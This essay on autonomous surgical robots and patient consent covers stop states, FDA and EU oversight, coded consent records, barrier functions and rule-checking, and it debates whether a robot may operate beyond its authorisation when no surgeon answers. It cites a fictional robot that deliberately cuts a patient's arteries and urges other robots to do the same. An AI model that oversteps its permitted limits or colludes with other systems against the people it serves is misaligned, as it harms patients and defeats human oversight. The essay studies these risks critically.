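IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, is the standard written specifically for surgical robots. It covers their basic safety and their essential performance, meaning the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. Where a machine needs an emergency stop, IEC 60601-1 requires that a single action trigger it and that stopping not create a further mechanical hazard.

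That second condition is hard to meet in soft tissue. A bone mill can usually lift its cutter and wait. A robot dissecting a gallbladder may be holding, heating or stretching something, and the patient keeps breathing after the robot stops. The robot's safe state, which it moves to when it must stop, therefore has to depend on what it is doing at the time.

| What the instrument is doing | What happens if it freezes | A safer response |
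|---|---|---|
| Holding the liver away from the gallbladder | Little changes for a few minutes | Hold still |
| Pressing on a bleeding point | The pressure continues, which helps her | Hold still and call the surgeon |
| Burning through tissue with an electric hook | Heat may spread to the bile duct or bowel | Switch off the current, then withdraw the hook |
| Pulling tissue tight for a cut | Her breathing may tear the tissue against the rigid arm | Slacken the grip slowly |

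Cutting power to the whole robot could be worse than any of these if it made an arm go limp and release the bleeding point.

Remote surgery raises a similar problem, because a surgeon in another building can lose control partway through. On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel removed a man's prostate in Florida from a console about 56 kilometres away, with a full team beside the patient. El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026), an opinion column about Chilean law, asks what protocol applies if the connection degrades mid-dissection, and raises the possibility of mandatory disconnection drills. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد*, an article in a Saudi-owned newspaper about Patel's operation, argues that a system must stay safe when the connection fails, with control passing quickly and clearly to the people beside the patient. It adds that the patient should hear the emergency plan beforehand.

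An autonomous robot needs a similar handover. A remote surgeon who loses the connection has been making the decisions and can telephone the team to explain them, but a surgeon who has only watched a robot for an hour may not know why it put its grasper where it did. In a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, the roboticist Russell Taylor calls for humans and robots to share an awareness of the situation and communicate their intentions clearly. If the robot announces each step before taking it, the surgeon will find it easier to take over.

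A stop button also cannot undo a cut. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, a talk by an FDA official (Agler, 2026), gives as the first risk of autonomy that a machine carries out an error before anyone can interrupt it. Scissors can cut through a duct before the surgeon notices the mistake and reaches the button. The robot should therefore pause for approval before any irreversible step that might be outside the patient's consent.

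### The FDA's position

The FDA's page on *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* describes robotically assisted devices as technology that a surgeon uses to control and move instruments. In September 2026 the agency published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling such devices (listed under 24 September in FDA's *CDRH New*, 2026). According to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026), the draft runs to 50 pages and covers topics including system delays, control of instrument movement, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training.

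The FDA's draft expressly excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, though the agency says some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's account, describes the robots covered as those under a qualified practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A Level 4 robot could fit either description, because it is autonomous but works under a surgeon's supervision. The draft probably doesn't cover it, given the express exclusion of autonomous systems.

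The FDA scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) invites patients as well as manufacturers and doctors, and says the aim is to better understand how to evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions and future policy among the topics. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so the agency may move fairly quickly.

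Existing rules might still make an autonomous robot harder to sell. Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class. The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but the manufacturer of a device in the highest class normally has to prove that the device itself is safe and effective. SAGES, the surgeons' society, argues in a white paper that these classes suit devices with fixed functions but fit poorly with tools that combine hardware and AI.

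In a separate paper from August 2026, the FDA considers how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper is a non-binding request for comments, and it is uncertain whether a surgical robot would count as such a device. Lenz explains that the paper's approach would grade risk by what the AI does, from giving information to acting fully autonomously, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. A decision to remove an inflamed appendix might be medically correct, and so acceptable under both criteria, but still exceed the patient's consent.

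The same paper proposes testing AI in roughly the way medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. The FDA's announcement describes this as assessing the device's competence before it reaches patients. Lenz lists clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviour and the ability to generalise as the qualities to test. Doctors also learn to stay within a patient's consent, and it would be reasonable to test any device that acts on a patient's body for that too.

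None of these accounts of the FDA's documents mentions the scope of a patient's consent. Nor do the changes that industry and patient groups have requested in the September draft, according to the summary in RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, which lists cybersecurity, consistency with other guidance, animal testing and simulation. The explanation is probably that consent to ordinary treatment belongs to the practice of medicine, which the agency leaves to others. (Trials are an exception. The Florida operation took place under an FDA research exemption, and the agency's rules normally require consent to take part in such a study.)

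The FDA already reviews labelling, so without regulating consent itself, it could require manufacturers to list every surgical action a robot can start by itself and what the robot does when the plan changes. The panel description for the Hamlyn Symposium's *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics* raises the question of whether consent becomes more procedural than informed when surgeons can't explain what a system does or how it fails. This list would let surgeons at least tell patients what the robot might do.

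### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. An autonomous surgical robot would almost certainly qualify. Article 14 would then require the manufacturer to design the robot so that people can oversee it effectively during use.

The people overseeing the robot must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. This wording is better than a requirement only to stop, because it rules out a robot that freezes with its hook still burning tissue.

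These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

Article 14 does not mention a patient's consent either, but it requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires respect for free and informed consent in medicine. A lawyer could therefore argue that the surgeon must be able to stop a robot from exceeding a patient's consent, even when the extra surgery would benefit the patient. ISO 14971 does not support that argument because it defines harm more narrowly.

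A manufacturer could give the surgeon a clear view, good training and a working stop button without making the robot display what the patient had agreed to. A surgeon who took over the case that morning and had never spoken to her might then watch the robot cross one of her limits without knowing there was a reason to stop it.

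## Writing consent limits into the machine

A robot can show a surgeon a patient's limits, or keep within them itself, only if its software stores them in a format it can use. A scan of the signed consent form is not enough, so someone has to turn the form into coded entries, match the entries to actions the robot can perform, and link those actions to places in the patient's body. A program then has to block any movement the entries don't allow. Details of the patient's limits can be lost at each step, so a robot may follow its record exactly and still go beyond what the patient agreed to.

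### The HL7 consent record

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, publishes FHIR, a format that hospital computer systems use to exchange medical records. FHIR includes a type of record for consent. According to HL7's *Resource Consent*, a draft for the next version of FHIR, this record can cover permission to share a patient's data, consent to or refusal of a specific treatment, and permission for research.

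The coded part begins with a default answer, permit or deny, and then lists exceptions. An exception can have exceptions, and the answer reverses at each level. For the woman with gallstones, the default could be deny, with an exception that permits keyhole removal of the gallbladder. An exception to that could bar a particular robot from doing the operation. This structure suits consent to surgery better than the individual fields do.

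| Limit on her consent | Field in the HL7 record | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| What may be done | Action | Fairly well, if a code exists for the operation |
| Which part of the body | None of its own | Only if the code for the operation includes the body part |
| For what purpose | Purpose | Poorly, because the field describes why someone is using her data, such as for payment or marketing |
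| Who may do it | Actor | Well, because an actor can be a device as well as a person |

The record also has no obvious place for the event that triggers a contingency consent, such as bleeding that the robot can't control through the small cuts. The draft removes the expression field, which might have held such a condition. A hospital could link the record to rules written in a separate policy language, but the robot's software would have to be able to interpret that language.

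These gaps exist because HL7 developed the record mainly for data sharing. HL7 describes only the privacy use as "fully modeled". People already use the record for other kinds of consent, but without a formal model. A 2017 HL7 draft carried a similar caveat. HL7's *StructureDefinition FASTConsent*, a current guide, covers only privacy consents and explicitly excludes advance directives. HL7's *PACIO Advance Healthcare Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide* goes further and has a consent record for healthcare agents, who decide for a patient, but that is still not a record of what one operation may include.

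Some of the rules for reading the record would misinterpret a patient's refusal of surgery. When codes form a hierarchy, denying one code also denies the broader codes above it. That makes sense for confidentiality, where someone barred from restricted data should also be barred from very restricted data. But a list of operations would normally put "open gallbladder removal" under "gallbladder removal". If a patient refused open surgery, a robot that looked up the broader code would find that she had refused any kind of gallbladder removal.

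The order of the entries can also cause trouble. If several exceptions apply, HL7 gives precedence to the one that appears first. If a clerk entered a general permission for emergency treatment above a patient's refusal of blood, a program that followed this rule would permit a transfusion. For surgery, a refusal should take precedence wherever it appears.

In HL7's consent record, the patient's own entries override the organisation's general policy, and the record can include a scan of the original form. HL7 requires anyone who makes a coded version that is not legally binding to identify it as a derivative, which fits the principle that a form is only evidence of consent. However, HL7 leaves enforcement to other software and recommends no single method for tracking changes. A robot that loaded the record the evening before surgery could miss a patient's change of mind that morning, so it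 should load the record again just before the first cut.

### Virtual fixtures and barrier functions

A coded record can exclude a patient's ovaries, but the software that drives a robot's motors works with positions and speeds. Engineers can translate the exclusion by mapping the organ to a region the robot may not enter. Russell Taylor, in his commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, calls for models of each patient that keep a robot's actions "within protective boundaries".

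Orthopaedic surgeons already work with such boundaries. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the MAKO robot, whose arm the surgeon moves by hand while cutting bone. When the tool reaches the edge of the planned region, a virtual fixture stops it from going farther. This works well because bone is stiff, so a plan made from a scan still fits when the patient is on the table. Soft organs shift between the scan and the operation, and can keep shifting during it.

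An autonomous instrument also needs time to slow down before it reaches a boundary. A control barrier function makes it do so. Let *h* be the distance from the instrument to the forbidden region. The rule is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the distance changes, and is negative when the instrument is approaching. The constant α, which engineers choose, sets how boldly the instrument may approach. The rule therefore caps the approach speed at α*h*. If α is 2 per second, the instrument may approach at 10 mm per second when it is 5 mm away, but only at 2 mm per second when it is 1 mm away. An instrument that started 5 mm away and always moved at the maximum speed would be 0.7 mm away after one second and 0.1 mm away after two. It would get ever closer without arriving.

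The rule can act as a filter on a robot whose movements come from a neural network. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, built a filter that changes the network's output only when a movement would break the rule, replacing it with the nearest movement that obeys it. The team also added margins for errors in its model of how the robot moves, and a second rule that keeps the robot close to positions in its training demonstrations, where the model is most reliable.

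They tested the filter on a research version of the da Vinci, with a forbidden sphere or cylinder between the instrument and the needle or gauze it had to pick up. Over ten trials, the unfiltered network entered the forbidden zone every time and the filtered one never did. In simulation, some filtered controllers still entered the zone, and one did so in 18 percent of trials when it had to retrieve gauze. When the same controller had to pick up a needle, it entered the zone in 5 percent of trials but finished the task without entering it in only 12 percent, so it may often have stayed out simply because it got stuck.

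Hu and colleagues prove that an instrument that starts outside the zone will stay outside it if the model's errors remain within the measured limits. But they placed the zones by hand and left finding them with a camera to future work. In a patient, errors in locating the organ may matter more than errors in moving the instrument.

Suppose the robot's map places an ovary 2 mm farther away than it really is. When the instrument is 3 mm from the ovary, the robot's estimate is 5 mm, so the rule allows 10 mm per second when it should allow only 6. At the maximum permitted speed, the instrument touches the ovary in just under half a second. At that moment, the robot's estimate is still 2 mm, so the rule allows the instrument to keep moving forward at 4 mm per second. The rule guarantees only that the instrument won't reach the ovary's position on the map.

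Engineers can subtract the largest likely error from the estimated distance. With a 2 mm margin, the instrument will stay clear of the ovary as long as the map is never wrong by more than 2 mm. The margin also reduces the working space, because if the map shows the organ 2 mm closer than it is, the instrument has to stay 4 mm from the real organ. This hardly matters for an ovary, which is a long way from the gallbladder, but it could matter a good deal for the main bile duct, because the robot may have to place a clip only a few millimetres from it.

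This is harder when the organ moves. Suppose the instrument is 1 mm from an organ, and the patient's breathing is pushing the organ towards it at 5 mm per second. The rule lets the gap close at no more than 2 mm per second, so the instrument has to back away at 3 mm per second or faster. If the robot treats the organ as stationary, it won't retreat, and the organ will hit the instrument.

Even a perfect map doesn't show why the robot is making a cut. If the gallbladder is stuck to the liver, the robot may need to remove a thin layer of liver with it. It could cut the same layer, with the same movement, to provide a sample for a research project the patient has never heard of. A boundary would allow both cuts or prevent both, but the patient's consent covers only the first. *HazardArena* (2026), a test of general-purpose robots, similarly pairs scenes with the same layout and required movement,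 where the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other because of what it means.

A no-go zone around the ovaries is useful if the patient doesn't want them touched for any reason. If she would accept having a twisted ovary untwisted but not removed, the robot also needs rules about which actions it may take and in what circumstances.

### SLEEC rules

In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published a method for writing such rules, which they called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, including Townsend, 2026) describes the method and the tools researchers have since built to check the rules.

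Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users first agree on broad principles, such as respect for a person's autonomy. They then choose something the robot can detect to stand in for each principle. For autonomy, this might be whether the person has said yes. Finally, they write rules in a fixed form, each stating what the robot does when an event happens and what it does instead if a certain condition holds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules govern how the robot responds to particular conditions and don't set its overall goals.

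*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that should open the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should refuse and explain why. If the user is highly distressed, however, it should open them even then. The paper points out that some earlier work translated "unless" into logic as "or", which creates inconsistencies once a rule has more than one exception, so it treats the exceptions as a chain instead. A precise translation is useful because standard reasoning software can then work out what the rules require, as *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) showed.

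Software can also look for rules that clash. Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a robot that looks after someone at home. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for help within two minutes. If the person is on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless they don't agree, in which case it must not call during those four minutes. If the person falls, tells the robot not to call, and the smoke alarm goes off, the first rule requires a call that the second forbids. The researchers resolve the conflict by cutting the ban to one minute.

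A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules together and can find rules that prevent the robot from doing something it should. It found that the robot could never call for help for someone unconscious on the floor, because an unconscious person can't agree to the call. The team changed the rule so that it forbids the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't agree. The original rule treated an unresponsive person as if they had refused, a mistake that would be just as dangerous in an operating room.

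However, the one-minute ban is a poor model for surgery. It suits a fire, which threatens everyone in the building, but a patient's refusal of blood still applies after a minute.

Consent can also change while a robot is working. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. Analysis with LEGOS-SLEEC showed that if the patient changed the consent settings during monitoring, one rule required the system to stop and another required it to continue, so the controller could do neither without breaking a rule. A robot operating on an awake patient who says "stop" could face the same conflict. Its rules have to state what it may still do to make her safe after she withdraws consent.

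### Five rules for the gallbladder operation

Suppose the woman with gallstones has agreed to let her surgeon supervise the robot from another building, with a second surgeon at the table. She has agreed to open surgery if nothing else will stop a bleed, but has refused blood in a signed and witnessed statement that applies even if her life is at risk. The robot can send orders to the hospital's blood bank. For illustration, an engineer might write these five rules.

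| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted steps | When the controller proposes a step, carry it out, unless it is not on her list of permitted steps, in which case hold still and ask the supervising surgeon. |
| Contingency | When clips and pressure have failed to stop a bleed, ask the supervising surgeon whether to open the abdomen, and do not start without approval. |
| Refusal of blood | When any person or program asks the robot to order blood for her, do not order it, and display her refusal. |
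| Bleeding | When blood loss passes a set rate, press on the bleeding point within 2 seconds and keep pressing until the supervising surgeon takes over. |
| Lost contact | When the supervising surgeon has been out of contact for 5 seconds, withdraw every instrument within 10 seconds. |

Her list of permitted steps includes pressing on a bleeding point, so the rule on permitted steps doesn't conflict with the bleeding rule. Each of the five rules seems sensible by itself.

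Now suppose an artery starts to bleed and the robot presses on it. Twenty seconds later, the connection to the surgeon fails. Once the connection has been down for 5 seconds, the lost-contact rule requires the robot to withdraw every instrument within the next 10 seconds. But the bleeding rule requires it to keep pressing until the surgeon takes over, which the surgeon can't do without a connection. The robot can't obey both rules, and if it withdraws its instruments, the patient may bleed to death.

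The lost-contact rule should give way, because its purpose is to leave the patient safe when nobody is supervising. The engineer can add an exception:

*When the supervising surgeon has been out of contact for 5 seconds, withdraw every instrument within 10 seconds, unless an instrument is pressing on a bleeding point, in which case keep that instrument still, withdraw the others and alert the team at the table.*

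That removes the clash but exposes another fault. Only the supervising surgeon can approve open surgery or take over from the robot, so while the connection is down, the robot will keep pressing and nobody can authorise it to do more. The patient agreed to open surgery in this situation, yet the rules prevent the robot from helping with it. The same kind of fault left an unconscious person on the floor. The engineer should change both rules so that the surgeon at the table can approve open surgery or take over when the supervising surgeon is out of contact.

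Suppose the hospital then adds its usual response to heavy bleeding, ordering blood, to the robot's bleeding rule. This conflicts with the patient's refusal. A checking tool would find the conflict, but it couldn't determine which rule should take priority. A safety engineer might well favour the bleeding rule because it protects her life. But she has already decided the matter, so the bleeding rule needs an exception for patients who have refused blood.

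Well-written rules can still fail if the robot misreads the situation. A rule about bleeding is useless if smoke hides the blood from the camera. Before cutting the cystic duct, surgeons try to obtain the "critical view of safety", a view clear enough to show which structures they are about to cut. According to *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), AI models that interpret images and text are unreliable at judging whether the surgeon has achieved this view. Their accuracy improved when the researchers had them answer a series of smaller questions before reaching a verdict, which also makes mistakes easier to trace.

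### Constraint, cost or gate

Engineers still have to decide what happens when the robot's next step is outside the patient's limits. They could make the limit absolute, weigh it against the benefit of the step, or make the robot wait until a person approves the step.

| Design | A growth on her ovary that nobody discussed | Blood that she has refused | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute constraint | The robot cannot operate on it | The robot cannot order it | A missing or mistaken entry can block treatment she would accept |
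| Cost weighed against benefit | The robot removes it if the estimated benefit is large enough | The robot orders it if the estimated benefit is large enough | An estimate can override her decision |
| Gate that a person opens | The robot waits for the surgeon | The robot orders it if the surgeon approves | The surgeon can open the gate without her permission |

An absolute constraint works even when the surgeon is not paying attention, and it is fairly easy to test. It suits steps the patient has refused but is too rigid for steps that nobody discussed, because no record can list everything a patient would accept.

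A penalty for crossing a limit avoids that rigidity, and its defenders could say that surgeons weigh considerations in the same way. But a large enough benefit would outweigh any refusal, as in the case of the broken needle, and even rare errors in estimating benefits would matter over many choices. A robot that chooses its next step every three seconds, as SRT-H's upper network did, makes 1,200 choices in an hour-long operation. If it overestimates a benefit by enough to outweigh the penalty in one choice out of 100,000, and the errors are independent, it will cross a limit in about one operation in 84. A higher penalty would make this rarer but would also make the robot more rigid.

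The gate is the best design for a step that the patient never discussed. The robot shows the surgeon what it has found, what it proposes to do and what the consent record contains. If the surgeon agrees, the gate should open for that step only. But the surgeon's approval doesn't create consent, and the gate provides no protection if the surgeon approves every request.

A robot could combine the designs according to whether the patient has permitted a step, refused it or never discussed it. It would weigh risks and benefits when choosing among the steps she has permitted, such as where exactly to place a clip. It would wait for approval before taking steps she never discussed, except small ones that are easy to undo, such as pressing on a bleed. It would treat a valid refusal that covers the situation as absolute. If the surgeon has good reason to think that the recorded refusal is wrong,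 someone should correct the record rather than press "approve", which would leave the mistake in place for the next alarm.

### Limits outside the learned controller

Many researchers are now building surgical robots around vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary words into movements. A surgeon could try to make such a robot respect the patient's consent by including the patient's limits in the instruction, such as "remove the gallbladder, but don't touch the ovaries".

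Tests of these models give little reason to rely on that. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on eight simulated surgical tasks, with 50 attempts at each. When the task was to clip one particular part of a blood vessel, the best model succeeded 72 percent of the time and the other three between 6 and 14 percent. When the models had to pick up gauze and place it on a bleeding organ, the best succeeded 2 percent of the time. One model performed worse when given longer, more explicit instructions, such as "pick up the gauze, not the needle", especially when it was trained on them.

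This was a simulation, and the researchers suspect that their inexpensive way of adapting the model to surgery had damaged its ability to process language. Better models may follow such instructions well. Even so, a limit that depends on how a network interprets the word "not" gives weak protection to a patient under anaesthetic.

Greater skill alone doesn't solve the problem. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined robots doing household tasks in simulation. Fifteen of the systems completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks but broke at least one safety rule in 18 to 28 percent of attempts, for example by pressing too hard or knocking into other objects. *HazardArena* adds that a clumsy robot can look safe merely because it fails to carry out a dangerous instruction. SRT-H's inability to remove an appendix was a stronger safeguard against an unwanted appendectomy than any rule could be.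 That protection will disappear as robots learn more. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) describes a single surgical model that worked on three makes of robot and was tested on a 29-step suturing sequence in pork belly.

Timing is another reason to check movements from outside the network. According to *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), these models typically produce a fixed-length batch of movements and carry it out without adjusting along the way, so the researchers added a safety gate. If a batch lasts two seconds, as SRT-H's did, an instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels 20 mm before the network takes in new observations. A barrier function can check the instrument's distance from a forbidden region many times during those two seconds.

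Uncertainty in the network's output is not a dependable alarm either. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) notes that it is only an indirect sign that something is going wrong. It is even less useful for enforcing consent, because the network could correctly identify a diseased appendix with high confidence when the robot has no permission to remove it.

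A consent check is easier to add to a robot built like SRT-H, because its upper network issues each instruction in words. A separate program could compare the instruction with the patient's record before passing it on. A barrier function would still have to check the movements, because the lower network might not do what the instruction describes. A single network that turns images directly into movement is harder to check, since it may never produce a description of its next step. Another program would then have to recognise the step, and it could also make mistakes.

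Keeping the limits separate is also practical, because each patient will have different limits and nobody can retrain a network for each one. Calinescu and colleagues make a similar point about their care robot, whose rules can be updated when consent changes, without full retraining. They would also use the rules in training, so that the robot learns to tell permitted situations from forbidden ones. That seems wise for surgery too, because a robot that seldom proposes a forbidden step will interrupt the surgeon less often.

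An outside check can still fail. If it uses the same camera and map as the network, an error in either source will affect both the check and the network. The check may also push the instrument into positions that were absent from the network's training, or leave the robot unable to finish a step it has started. Hospitals would need evidence about how the whole system behaves, including when the check intervenes.

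Simulation could supply some of that evidence. In the talk reported by Health Data Management, Unberath described building a digital copy of an operating room from recordings of the real one. His team had a humanoid robot clear away bottles in many variations of the simulated room, then tried a selected version of the software on a physical robot. Engineers could similarly test whether a robot respects consent by keeping the anatomy and bleeding identical and changing only the patient's record. If one simulated patient has accepted open surgery and another has refused it even to save her life, the robot should behave differently when they bleed.

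## Who may authorise a departure, and who answers for it

A robot that needs a surgeon's approval depends on a surgeon being able to give it. Suppose the woman with gallstones is bleeding from an artery near her liver, and the supervising surgeon, in another building, has just lost connection. She agreed beforehand that a surgeon could open her abdomen if clips and pressure failed to stop a bleed, but nobody asked her whether the robot could make that decision. Assume the robot has the skill to open her abdomen, which SRT-H did not, and that nobody at the table can operate.

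### Only a human may decide

On the strictest view, only a human may authorise surgery beyond a patient's consent, and until someone does, the robot may only stabilise her and call for help. The argument is that going beyond her consent requires a judgement that she needs the further step, and that only a human can answer for that judgement.

Jones and Bramstedt reach a similar view for a different reason. Their framework for developers would deny robots unrestricted autonomy and let the surgeon stop or override them at all times. They rely on the precautionary principle, "better safe than sorry", and present the framework as a guardrail "for now". That reason would weaken if robots proved safer than surgeons, but the argument from accountability wouldn't, because even a very safe robot couldn't answer for its decisions.

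A further reason for caution comes from one of their fictional cases, in which a robot connected to others online deliberately cuts the main artery and vein to a patient's leg during a hernia repair and encourages the other robots to do the same. Such malice is far-fetched, but an ordinary software error could also reach every hospital that uses the same robot, whereas a surgeon's bad judgement harms only that surgeon's patients.

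### What counts as stabilising

Stabilising a patient can reasonably mean taking an action that slows the harm, makes no new wound and leaves the surgeon free to choose any treatment afterwards. Pressing on the bleeding point qualifies, but placing a clip where blood hides the anatomy does not, because the clip might close the main bile duct. Suction does little harm but doesn't stop the bleeding. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that clears blood by itself when brain and eye signals suggest that the surgeon's mental workload is high. This helps the surgeon concentrate, but it would do little for the patient when no surgeon is available.

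Whether pressure stabilises the patient also depends on how soon help arrives. If she is losing half a litre a minute, she will lose two litres, or 40 percent of her blood, in four minutes. If pressure stops four fifths of the bleeding, the same loss takes 20 minutes. That is enough time if a surgeon can arrive in ten minutes, but if nobody can come for an hour, the robot is probably only delaying her death.

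A hospital that has put a woman to sleep and started operating is in a different position from a passer-by, who usually has no common-law duty to rescue anyone. This weakens the defence a supporter of the strict view might offer, that the robot would then merely fail to rescue her, whereas opening her abdomen without authority would wrong her. Somebody also decided, perhaps months earlier, that the robot would only press and call if no surgeon answered. Rudzicz and Saqur (2020) observe in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* that people often discuss the risks of using AI in health care but rarely the risks of not using it.

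The designers and the hospital have therefore already chosen to have the robot hold back, and they have to justify that choice. They can do so if they also make sure that someone who can operate is close by. Otherwise, the patient could bleed to death because the rule forbids the robot from performing an unauthorised operation.

### The patient decides beforehand

On a less strict view, the robot may also carry out further steps that the patient approved before surgery. This view assumes that a patient may give contingency consent and may accept a machine as the operator. If our patient had agreed that the robot could open her abdomen when pressure failed and no surgeon answered, the robot would be acting within her consent.

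The robot would still have to judge whether the event had happened. A condition such as "if the bleeding gets out of control" leaves most of the decision to the robot, and most of its alarms may be false. A better condition would name things the robot can measure. For example, the patient might agree to open surgery if two minutes of pressure have failed, she has lost a litre of blood and is still bleeding, and nobody has answered repeated calls. The robot could still get this wrong, so she would need to know roughly how often.

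The patient has made the decision herself, the surgeon can answer for how it was explained to her, and the hospital can answer for relying on the robot's measurements. Someone who holds the strict view could still object that no accountable person makes the decision at the moment of the cut. The strict view is persuasive when a machine would be deciding for the patient, but much less so when it is doing what she asked.

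### The robot decides when nobody answers

On the most permissive view, the robot may act in an emergency on its own estimate of the patient's interests. This view has four premises: she will probably die without the further step, she has not refused it, no human can decide in time, and acting is likely to leave her better off than waiting.

*Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues, 2019) suggests that if a surgeon operating remotely loses the signal, the robot's autonomous features could continue the operation and save the patient's life. Its examples include battlefields and space stations, where there may be nobody else to operate.

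They also object that the robot's software might be faulty, that it would be unclear who was responsible for what the robot did, and that if a robot can take over, the surgeon may be there only "to provide responsibility". The last objection is not decisive, because a robot much worse than a surgeon might still be better than nothing. Their suggestion that a cyberattack could trigger autonomous surgery is harder to accept, since an attacker who can cut the connection may also have tampered with the robot.

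The case for the permissive view can be stronger than one might expect. Suppose that one alarm in five is real, that half the patients with a real emergency die if nobody operates, and that opening an abdomen needlessly kills one patient in 100. If the robot waits, ten patients die for every 100 alarms. If surgery by the robot reduced the death rate in real emergencies from 50 to 20 percent, about five would die if it acted on every alarm. Acting on every alarm would lead to fewer deaths than waiting as long as surgery brought the death rate in real emergencies below 46 percent.

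Those figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the large, needless wounds of the other 80 patients. Still, if good evidence supported a robot and nobody could come, it would be hard to defend a rule that let a woman die because nobody had asked for her permission.

In planned surgery, however, the surgeon can ask the patient at the clinic, so the permissive view is needed only for unforeseen events and for patients nobody could ask, such as a wounded soldier.

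The three views give these answers when she is bleeding, pressure has failed and no surgeon is available.

| What she said about the robot opening her abdomen | Only a human may decide | The patient may decide beforehand | The robot may decide if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agreed | Keep pressing and calling | Open | Open |
| Nobody asked her | Keep pressing and calling | Keep pressing and calling | Open if that seems better for her |
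| She refused, even to save her life | Keep pressing and calling | Keep pressing and calling | Keep pressing and calling |

### Can a surgeon take over in time?

All three views prefer a surgeon's decision when one is available, so it matters how well surgeons supervise. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) distinguishes two ways of passing control to a human. In the first, the supervisor watches constantly and decides when to step in, which is a heavy burden and requires predicting the robot's next move. In the second, the robot asks for help when its uncertainty is high. A hospital would want both, because a robot can make a mistake without registering any uncertainty.

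A human operator can take control of a robot quickly. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take over an industrial robot in 20 trials, and then tightened the bolt in 19 of them. In the other trial, the operator hadn't noticed that the robot had collided with itself. The timing began when the robot stopped, so it excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it.

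In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) timed six hospital teams in Dresden responding to a simulated cardiac arrest during robotic surgery. The teams took an average of 58 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round. After training, they took an average of 32 seconds in an unannounced round three to five months later. The slowest attempt took 106 seconds. Surgeons dim the lights for this kind of operation, and only two of the six teams turned them back on in the first round.

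The exercise involved neither bleeding nor an autonomous robot, so the times are only a rough guide. But practice could make a real difference to a patient losing half a litre of blood a minute, who would lose almost half a litre in 58 seconds and about a quarter of a litre in 32.

A surgeon who is watching closely may still accept the robot's mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, this bias leads people both to follow bad advice and to do nothing when the computer hasn't prompted them. No method reliably removes it, and it is more likely when people are busy, the task is complex and time is short, as in a surgical emergency.

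Some evidence of this comes from a study by Leon and colleagues, described in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. After seeing experts' answers, the surgeons changed 7.6 percent of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6 percent the other way. Their main error had been to accept reasoning that was plausible but wrong. They were judging written answers, and a surgeon watching a robot move would usually have less time to think.

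Surgeons might also lose the skill they need to take over from the robot. The best evidence is conflicting and comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the doctors' centres began using it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each period lasted only three months, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

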